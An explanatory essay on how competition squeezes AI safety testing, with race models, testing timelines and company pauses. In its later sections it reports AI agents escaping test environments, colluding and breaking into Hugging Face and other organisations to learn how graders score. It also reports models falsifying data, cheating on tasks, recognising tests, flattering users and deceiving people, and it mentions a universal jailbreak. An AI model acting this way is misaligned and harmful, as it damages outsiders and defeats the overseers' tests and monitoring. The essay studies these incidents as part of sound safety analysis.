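John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, explained its approach to investigating accidents in a 2012 essay, *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture*. Engineers involved in an accident can describe in detail, without fear of punishment, what they did and when, what effects they saw, and what they had expected and assumed. Allspaw argues that an engineer's action made sense to them at the time, and that if nobody finds out why, it will probably make sense to another engineer later.

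These reviews have advantages over those in hospitals. Computers log most actions, so engineers can reconstruct a timeline without relying on memory. Engineers can also often build the repair themselves instead of asking another department for new equipment. They still need time to do it, which Google's limit on emergencies and manual work helps to protect. Neither account compares failure rates with and without postmortems, so they show how the practice works but not how many outages it prevents.

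### Who answers for a mistake?

A patient harmed by a mistake may reasonably want somebody to answer for it. Fear of punishment may also make people more careful, and staff who know they can avoid punishment by reporting a mistake might take less care.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has flown airliners, replies in his book *Just Culture* that punishment is only one form of accountability. People can also be accountable by explaining what they did to victims and colleagues, and by helping to prevent it from happening again. He would ask who has been hurt, what they need and whose job it is to provide it. A dismissed nurse is unlikely to help with any of this.

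Dekker also warns about hindsight. According to Dobbe's summary in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), investigators who know how an event ended tend to focus on what the operator did wrong rather than on what was logical at the time. They may therefore find negligence where a colleague in the same position would have done the same.

Nancy Leveson argues that operator error is a product of the working environment, so preventing it means changing that environment. Dobbe applies her ideas to a fatal crash in Florida in 2016. A Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the road, and the company pointed out that the driver had not noticed the lorry either. American investigators found human errors, but also found that the car's design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods, a problem that would have remained in every other Tesla with that design if they had only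 blamed the driver.

Both replies are convincing for honest mistakes, and most mistakes seem to be honest. According to SKYbrary, investigators very rarely find gross negligence or substance abuse in aviation incidents. But reckless people are probably the least likely to report themselves, so finding them also takes independent evidence, such as the radar recordings that Danish investigators use.

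Leveson's argument also applies to managers, who are under pressure too, so without some limit it could excuse everyone. One limit is to protect individual staff while holding the organisation liable. Caskey and Ozel found that the link between profit targets and injuries was weaker where an injury cost the employer more. A regulator could fine an airline for ignoring a hazard that its pilots had reported, without punishing the pilots. The airline might then prefer not to receive such reports, which is a reason for someone else to collect them, as NASA does.

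## How does competition cut into AI developers' time for safety work?

Testing a model, investigating a strange result and repairing the cause all take time, and an AI company that takes an extra month gives its rivals a month to catch up. Whether it takes that month depends on how close the rivals are and how much it would lose by coming second. Researchers analysed this kind of race years before today's companies were in one.

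### The danger of a close rival

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ. The team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is:

score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after any disaster. The "enmity" e is 0 for teams that don't mind who wins and 1 for teams that think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

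Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more likely, by ε, to cause a disaster. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n)

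If this comes to more than 1, they choose total safety.

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Both would do better by keeping s at 1, since each would still win half the time and there would be no disaster. But either team could then gain by lowering its own s slightly.

With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80%. A team with a one in five chance of winning is less likely to suffer from its own recklessness, but cutting safety helps it as much as it would with fewer teams. Lower enmity reduces the danger, and two teams take every precaution when enmity (e) is 0.5.

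Knowing more about the race usually makes it more dangerous. The table gives the chance of disaster when e = 1 and μ = 2. At these values, skill matters more than in the example above.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

If everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts its safety until the runner-up would rather lose than take the risk needed to overtake it. The leader's safety level is then its lead divided by e. With e = 1, a lead of 0.8 leaves a 20% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90% chance.

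Extra teams make the race safer, however, if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then probably a strong team that had no need to take safety risks. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes agreements between teams harder to reach.

AI companies can try each other's models as soon as they are released, so they are probably closest to the bottom row. The theoretical model's weakest assumption is that every precaution slows development. Owners of nuclear reactors had reason to take precautions that also kept the reactors running, and an AI company has a similar reason to stop its AI model from deleting customers' files. The theoretical model fits best where customers would not notice a missing precaution.

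### When only the leader pauses

In a newer model, a disaster can be worse than losing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, considers two states that might build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all economically valuable work. A state can race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make its AI safe, which slows it down, though it can still win.

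Depending on the conditions, rational states may both pause, both race, or each prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat. In the remaining case, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races.

Their formulas allow a worked example of Subversion. Suppose the two states are bitter rivals and fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. Suppose also that the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both race or both pause. The leader then does better by pausing, even though it expects the laggard to race. Compared with both racing, its pause raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38% but cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 6% (38% × 15%).

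The laggard will join the pause only if:

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1

C is the cost of a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win, and W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. P is the leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and s is the safety level of a state that races, here 0.85. B measures how much racing helps, here 1.5, and e is now the constant 2.718. With W = 1, the laggard in the example joins once C reaches about 3.6. A state level with its rival joins at 1.6, and one far behind joins at 4.2. Falling further behind makes a state more willing to race because racing more than quadruples its small chance of winning.

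In The New Indian Express, the policy commentator Aditya Sinha applied this model to Amodei's proposals for slowing AI, which include tighter limits on China's access to chips. He argued that a laggard stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. The formula supports his argument, but chip limits could still reduce the danger. If the leader in the example doubles its lead and pauses, the laggard keeps racing, but its chance of winning falls from 38% to 8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 1%.

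These numbers depend on assumptions that nobody can check. The 15% comes from surveys of AI researchers. States in the model also choose only once, whereas real governments and companies can respond to each other.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put 338 participants in pairs and had them choose, over several rounds, between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which paid more and moved them forward one and a half steps. Each unsafe choice also raised a participant's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

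Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often players chose the unsafe option, and neither did their general attitude to risk. The researchers had set out to find these two effects. When they looked for other patterns, they found that the odds of an unsafe choice nearly doubled after the rival had made one. Players who were behind also took more risks, but this result was weaker and depended on what else the analysis included. The participants were not running AI companies, and both patterns need to be confirmed in a new experiment because they were found after the planned tests had failed.

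### From months of testing to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months before its release in 2023, but was giving testers only days with its new model, o3. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that, according to these people, OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester calling the change "reckless".

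The testing times that companies and their outside testers publish give a fuller picture. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects those published up to April 2026. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, but the entries quote the original documents. Many of these are system cards, the reports that companies publish about a new model's abilities and safety tests. The table adds two models from September 2026.

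| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Experts recruited by OpenAI | Recruitment began about 7 months before |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Experts recruited by OpenAI | About 2.5 months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks (accounts differ) |
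| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

The time for testing models before release fell from months to days, mostly by late 2024, and has since varied without a clear trend. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most of the serious risks. METR came closest to that, with access to GPT-5 four weeks before release.

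The table could mislead in either direction because companies often do not publish testing times, the testers had different jobs, and the companies' own staff may have tested for much longer. A short testing time can also have causes other than a rushed release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that similar American organisations got access to that model, so the British institute's exclusion seems to have had more to do with nationality than with time. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, adds that the decision caused concern in the British government.

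### What three days are enough for

Automated tests let an evaluator do far more in a day than was possible in 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one of Apollo's simulated research tasks. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100 runs. Three days would have been plenty if Apollo had needed only a large number of runs.

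But in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning included the possibility that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Apollo concluded that, because of this awareness and the limited time, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether the model was safe. Solving this problem requires someone to design a test that the model does not recognise, and running the same test more times would not help.

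Apollo had already run short of time with Claude Opus 4.6. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had by then spent several weeks delaying parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. Apollo still got only three days for testing. A company can evidently slow down without giving outside testers much more time, perhaps because the version worth testing is ready only near the end.

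Repairs made late in development can also go unchecked. Before the release of GPT-5.5, experts at the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a way of getting past the model's safeguards on a wide range of forbidden requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the weakness, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Customers therefore had to take OpenAI's word that the repair worked.

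More time would not solve every problem in safety testing. METR (2026) tried to estimate the longest software task, measured by how long a person would need, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete in half of its attempts. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's cheating as failure, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR trusted neither figure. It also warned that future models might learn to hide misbehaviour, and that checking for this requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which testers don't get in an ordinary pre-release evaluation.

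### Frequent releases

Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists four safety summaries that the company published or updated in the six weeks from 24 September to 5 November 2026, including one for Gemini 4 Argon. The list is only a rough guide to how often Google releases a new model, because some summaries cover specialised audio or image models and an updated summary does not always mean a new model.

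Suppose a company released four new models in six weeks, and an outside group spent 20 business days testing each. The testing would take 16 weeks in total, so the group would have to test nearly three models at once, on average, to keep up. A group with one experienced team would either fall behind or do less on each model, as the overloaded safety team did in the queueing example.

Developers can release models often without being careless. Software teams found that small changes are easier to check and undo, and a new model that differs little from the last one may not need a full set of tests. But it is hard to know in advance that the difference is small. For instance, METR detected more cheating in its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested in the same way.

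### Promises that companies loosened

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to publish information about its models' abilities, limits and risks. It then released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most advanced model at the time, without a safety report. A spokesperson said the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but it had still not appeared a week later, Fortune (2025) reported. Google later published a short report and said it would release a fuller one "once per model family".

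Fortune noted in the same month that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model a frontier model. The exemption is reasonable if OpenAI applies it consistently, but the company decides for itself which models qualify.

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic sorted models into levels of danger, with stricter safeguards at each level, and promised to define level 4 before it reached level 3. It later changed that promise, and in May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections but without everything it had promised for level 4. The company told Obsolete, for the article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. It later added that its current policy specified the abilities that would put a model at level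 4. The original promise had also included detailed tests to give early warning of those abilities.

There is no mention of rivals in these explanations, and a company may have good reasons to revise a policy it wrote before it knew much about the risks. But in April 2025 OpenAI added a clause about competition to its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would announce any such adjustment and would check beforehand that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

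Anthropic's February 2026 policy dropped the company's commitment to stop on its own if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while others went ahead. This is the Subversion case, but Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion to the leader in the worked example. Either conclusion can follow from Roussel and colleagues' model, depending on how bad a catastrophe would be and how far ahead the leader is.

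### Rivals, investors and governments

The leading companies are now very close. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. In April, the Chinese company DeepSeek said its V4 model was three to six months behind the best models, Transformer reported. If a company is three months ahead, waiting 20 business days for outside tests uses up almost a third of its lead.

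Delaying a release for safety tests also means losing sales. If a new model would bring in an extra $500 million a month, waiting four weeks would cost about $460 million in sales, far more than the tests themselves. The cost of waiting also rises with demand, as it did in metal mines when prices were high.

Investors may add to the pressure. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, though OpenAI said it would wait until at least the following year while it continued its safety work. Once listed, the companies will be expected to meet analysts' profit forecasts, which seemed to lead other employers to neglect safety, though analysts may also provide useful scrutiny.

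Governments add to the competitive pressure. The White House does not want the United States to lose its lead over China, and Sinha quotes the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China got ahead. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, this belief corresponds to the maximum advantage for the winner, which leaves the least room for either country to pause. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, took the opposite view at a Senate hearing. According to Transformer, she said that the winner of any AI race between the US and China "is the AI".

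Security experts disagree about whether faster AI development is more dangerous. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage warns that racing makes developers cut corners and could lead to catastrophic accidents or war. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that much of the danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, because governments may miscalculate. If she is right, faster development could make the world more stable. But her argument is about war between states, and shortening that period would still leave developers less time to test.

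### Customers, staff and courts

Some market pressures favour caution. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model agree with almost anything users told it. Obsolete reports that an employee boasted the company had never shipped an update to the model so quickly, and that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The market punished the mistake quickly because customers noticed the fault and the company could undo it.

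Customers do less to prevent harm when it falls on someone else. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that had nothing to do with their task. Some technology executives argued that customers abandon AI agents that misbehave. Sinha replied that these agents had attacked outsiders, not customers, so no customer's choice would have prevented the attack. He considers legal liability a better remedy, but it works only after the harm, and no insurer can cover a small chance of a worldwide catastrophe. Liability left a similar gap in nuclear power.

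Staff have more influence than customers over faults the public cannot see. Several heads of AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, shortly after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the technology. Staff can also leave to compete with their old employer. Researchers who lost confidence in OpenAI's leadership founded Anthropic, which gave safety-minded staff another place to work but also added a competitor.

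Damage to reputation is the only penalty for breaking most voluntary promises, and concern about it has sometimes been enough to support an expensive decision. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model's abilities had increased so much, although it could have sold the model widely. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that decision came from the company's concern for its reputation and how much from its view of the danger.

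### Could safety work lose the race?

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety work is too cheap to matter in a race between countries. The essay estimates that the tests then required or proposed by American safety bills would cost a company about $25 million, perhaps a thousandth of the cost of training a leading model. People at AI companies suggested that 1% was fairer, because it includes staff and delay. Stricter rules might add another 1%. If the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, the combined 2% cost would reduce its effective lead to 9.8 times.

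The essay equates a tenfold lead in computing power with one to two years. If each doubling adds the same amount of time, the fall from 10 to 9.8 shortens the lead by about three to six days. Even if the true loss were five times as large, it would be about a month at most.

This is a convincing reply to the claim that ordinary testing would let China win. It is less convincing for competition between companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic can be days apart and neither has ten times the other's computing power. The estimate also covers only tests, audits and paperwork. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that monitoring and formal safety arguments have "significant costs", though he thought they were justified. Amodei argued that slowing AI's self-improvement from extremely fast to somewhat fast would give up little strategic advantage.

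How much a company loses by waiting also depends on which work it stops. While outsiders test a finished model, the company can keep training the next one, so it loses sales but little of its technical lead. If it stops training, it may lose both sales and its lead.

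## What have AI developers gained by delaying or stopping to investigate?

AI companies have stopped or delayed work often enough since 2025 to allow some comparison, though most of what outsiders know about these pauses comes from the companies. Investigations have produced clearer results than delays, because they identified causes or uncovered unnoticed incidents. Some delays kept doubtful models from customers. In other cases a company wanted time to improve its security and its models' alignment (making a model behave as people intend), and it is too early to tell whether the time helped.

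### Why GPT-4o flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o agree with almost everyone. It began withdrawing the update three days later and published a review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. In the review, OpenAI traced the fault mainly to a new training reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs up, which had probably weakened another reward that kept flattery in check.

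OpenAI also failed to act on a warning before the release, when some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company went ahead because the automated tests, none of which measured flattery, looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version. A longer wait might have changed nothing, because the testers had already noticed the problem and OpenAI had not yet made such problems a formal reason to stop a launch.

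The company promised to change that and to start testing for flattery, and it kept at least the second promise. The system card for GPT-5, released that August, reports that the model scored 0.052 on a flattery test where GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). In early samples of real conversations, flattery was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the improvement can't all be credited to the review, but OpenAI now had a test that it had lacked in April.

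### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected an intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI was responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* that OpenAI had not known an agent had escaped its test environment.

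In an outside inquiry published in August, METR found that about 1,200 agents had been in contact when they should have been working separately, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the graders scored the test, not stealing the answers.

The fix depends on why the agents broke out. Locking the answers away would stop agents from breaking out to copy them, but agents trying to learn what a grader rewards would still have a reason to break out. The inquiry also meant that others besides OpenAI judged its failure. In September the writer Jasmine Sun said on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that new reports showed the incident was much worse than people first thought.

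It is harder to say what the inquiry changed at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, named the incident as one of two reasons for slowing down and listed tighter security for the company's research systems, more monitoring of its models' written reasoning and more alignment research. The incident might have led to all of these measures even without the inquiry.

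It is also unclear whether such behaviour has ended. On 28 September the research lab Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to break into a Canadian government website. According to KTVU, Transluce said it could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, though the tactics resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents.

### A search through 141,000 test runs

OpenAI's announcement prompted other companies to look for similar incidents. Nine days later, Anthropic reported that its staff had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three unnamed organisations.

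A spot check would probably have missed these intrusions. If each happened in a single run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 2% chance of including at least one of them, and a random half of all the runs would have had a one in eight chance of including all three. Reading every run at ten minutes each would take one person about 12 years of full-time work, so a search this large almost certainly needs automated help. It also needs complete records of old tests, so a company has to decide to keep them before it knows why it will need them.

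Three is a minimum, because the search could find only what its method could detect. Even so, this is one of the best-supported benefits in the record. Anthropic learned about real harm that its ordinary monitoring had apparently missed, and could then tell the victims and correct its tests.

In early September, Anthropic described its response to the incidents and introduced a system that monitors business customers for misuse without storing their data (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). Monitoring customers differs from containing a model during tests, so this system is weak evidence that Anthropic fixed the original problem.

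Other companies were slower. KTVU lists a similar attack by a Meta model, which Meta disclosed on 5 August and blamed on a badly configured test. In September, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. If Google knew in May, an early warning might have led OpenAI and Anthropic to check their own tests before the attack on Hugging Face. Before 1974, an airline could similarly learn of a hazard and tell only its own pilots.

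### What the delays have produced

Delays are harder to judge than investigations because a delay may succeed without producing any visible evidence. The table separates results companies have reported from benefits that they have only intended so far or that outsiders cannot confirm.

| What waited | For how long | Reported result | Not yet shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Almost a week | Tests eased a specific worry | That the tests would have caught a real danger |
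| One stage of Astra's training, August 2026 | Two weeks | OpenAI began to strengthen its safeguards | Fewer escapes and attacks |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, autumn 2026 | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 instead, in November | Customers did not get a model that had done badly in alignment tests | That GPT-6.2 lacks the same faults |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | Staff moved to safety work, and secure computing clusters | A better-aligned model that is harder to steal |
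| Use of new Anthropic models in capabilities research | 14 days each | None so far | Faults found before a model helps to build the next one |
| General release of Anthropic's new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve | None so far | Less misuse |

In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was nearly ready for release, might help someone make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing their own launches, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at over $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than feared, and Anthropic released it. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report, also reports that Amodei found the decision painful.

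The week's delay was useful even though the model turned out to be safe enough to release, because nobody knew that at the start and the tests could have changed the decision. Anthropic had already planned in writing to add safeguards, weaken the model or postpone it further if it proved more dangerous.

OpenAI's delays in August 2026 were longer and had several purposes. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's safety policy calls "critical". *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* (Fiegerman, 2026) reports that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. According to Harrison Dupré, OpenAI also stopped Astra's reinforcement training for two weeks, put later training plans on hold and began rewriting the safety policy. Reinforcement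 training is a later stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.

Mia Glaese, a safety lead at OpenAI, said at the time that work was "very far" from being back to normal. Yet GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement. Apollo's three days of testing were not enough for it to vouch for the model. The delay may have made OpenAI's own systems safer to work with, but it did much less to give outsiders evidence about the model.

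### The model that OpenAI shelved

Later that month OpenAI halted the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it deceived people more often and had more trouble keeping to permitted tasks.

This case is stronger evidence than most announcements of caution because a company that sells access to its models gave up a launch over a test result while its rivals were days or weeks away. The decision protected customers from any harm GPT-6.1 would have done, although nobody can measure the harm from a model that never came out.

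thezvi noted in *AI #196* that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but the release doesn't show that OpenAI fixed the faults. Developers can often raise a test score by training on situations like those in the test, and the same misbehaviour may then appear in situations the test doesn't cover. Good evidence would be that GPT-6.2 did better than GPT-6.1 on tests nobody had used in making the fix, and then misbehaved less often in real use.

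OpenAI says it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, and that this put it at a disadvantage. It did not know whether other companies were applying comparable standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports this and adds that TechCrunch connected the pause with a series of safety incidents.

### What Anthropic did with its six weeks

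Anthropic's delay differs from these because no particular model had failed a test. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that the company had decided not to train its next generation of models until its security and alignment improved, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

Amodei had explained his views on slowing down in September, in the first of his two essays on pace, which Ball (2026) summarises in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. He considered a well-known call for a pause in 2023 premature, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He had since changed his mind, partly because AI had begun to speed up AI research and partly because of the attack on Hugging Face.

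Mathur says the dozens of technical staff who moved first came mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), and that some of the 100 or more who followed were senior team leaders. Mathur also says Anthropic built isolated computing clusters to make a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) harder to steal. The company was also improving its training data, and checking whether new training methods would make models less safe or harder to monitor before adopting them.

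If 100 people are transferred to safety work for six weeks, they do about 12 person-years of work, compared with about 100 if they stay for a year. Transferring staff could therefore matter much more than the delay, provided that they stay and learn the work quickly.

Anthropic has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. This is a gain, but it is unclear how much of it came from the postponement, because some of the repairs might have happened anyway. Amodei said the number was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. The total also doesn't measure severity, and one major repair might protect the weights more than thousands of minor ones.

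Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. It still had recent models on offer, having released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that the delay cost much. Anthropic had already told investors about it in a filing on 26 October, before its shares went on sale, describing it as a delay of "more than a month" to protect its weights. The share price rose by 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, according to WPXI. But a stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy, so we can't infer from the rise what investors thought of the delay.

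An earlier decision may have required a greater sacrifice. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead.

### How six weeks can become three days

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead and its rivals kept going, six weeks would use up nearly half that lead.

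The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, instead estimated how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive anywhere because of the delay. Its median estimate was two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

The two figures are compatible because Anthropic postponed one training run while its research continued. Its staff can keep improving training methods and data with help from existing models, and pretraining will benefit from what they have learned when it starts in January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) cites a note to the essay in which Amodei says that smaller experiments have continued and will make up for some of the delay, though by no means all of it.

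The remaining loss could be small. Suppose the new model would make Anthropic's research 5% faster than the best older models can. Getting it 42 days late would then lose the company 42 × 0.05 = 2.1 days of research. If the new model would instead double the speed of research, the same delay would lose 42 days. The 5% is made up, and the AI Futures Project's model is much more elaborate, but the loss depends on how much the new model improves on the old ones, not only on the length of the delay.

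So a company can fall well behind a rival while the world gains almost no time. But Anthropic delayed mainly to finish its security work before there were new weights to steal. The delay served that purpose if the security was ready in January and would not have been in November, regardless of how soon dangerous capabilities arrive elsewhere.

### Why a short wait can do more than a long delay

Anthropic's 14-day rule seems to sacrifice less. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety work is exempt, so researchers can examine the model during the wait. Amodei calls the rule an experiment. He wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let a qualified agency extend that period.

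According to the AI Futures Project's estimates, repeating this wait for every model would delay dangerous capabilities by more than the six-week postponement does. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence, shown in the last column.

| Waiting period for every new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
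|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The effect builds up because each model helps to make the next. In a simple version, the speed of research is proportional to the ability of the model that researchers are using, and ability grows at a rate k when they use each new model immediately. If they must wait L days, they always work with a model from L days ago. The growth rate falls to r, where

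r = k × e^(−rL)

If k is 1% a day and there is no wait, ability grows tenfold in about 230 days. A 14-day wait lowers the growth rate, r, to 0.88% a day, and the same growth takes about 261 days. A 60-day wait lowers r to 0.67%, and it takes about 344 days. The two waits add about 30 and 114 days, more than their own length, because each slower generation also slows the next.

These figures are only an illustration, and the published estimates are uncertain too. Lifland generously assumed that the 60-to-90-day rule would start in January 2027 and cover every improvement, however small. Amodei's version covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", which might let a company make several modest improvements in a row without having to wait.

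The wait also has to be long enough for faults to appear, and by the earlier calculation, a slow-to-appear fault will often stay hidden for the full 14 days. Two weeks may still be useful practice, because Anthropic can find out whether its staff follow the rule and how much work it disrupts before a law requires everyone to wait longer.

Gould and Bostock's main objection is that a 60-day wait would gain too little time, about four months by their calculation, because research would continue with models that are only slightly older. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before the most critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

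### Proposals to slow down together

A company that delays alone puts itself at a disadvantage and may gain the public little time, so several people have proposed shared rules. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI staff in early September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, though agreement could be difficult.

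Amodei has hoped that setting an example would be enough to get rivals to adopt some practices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy good practices because recruits and customers ask for them. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. There is some evidence of copying. Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee, and OpenAI then made the same promise. Other companies have followed less readily on pace. Google, for example, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

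Amodei now wants a law. Besides the risk assessments and blocking powers described earlier, it would require outside tests, waiting periods and embedded evaluators.

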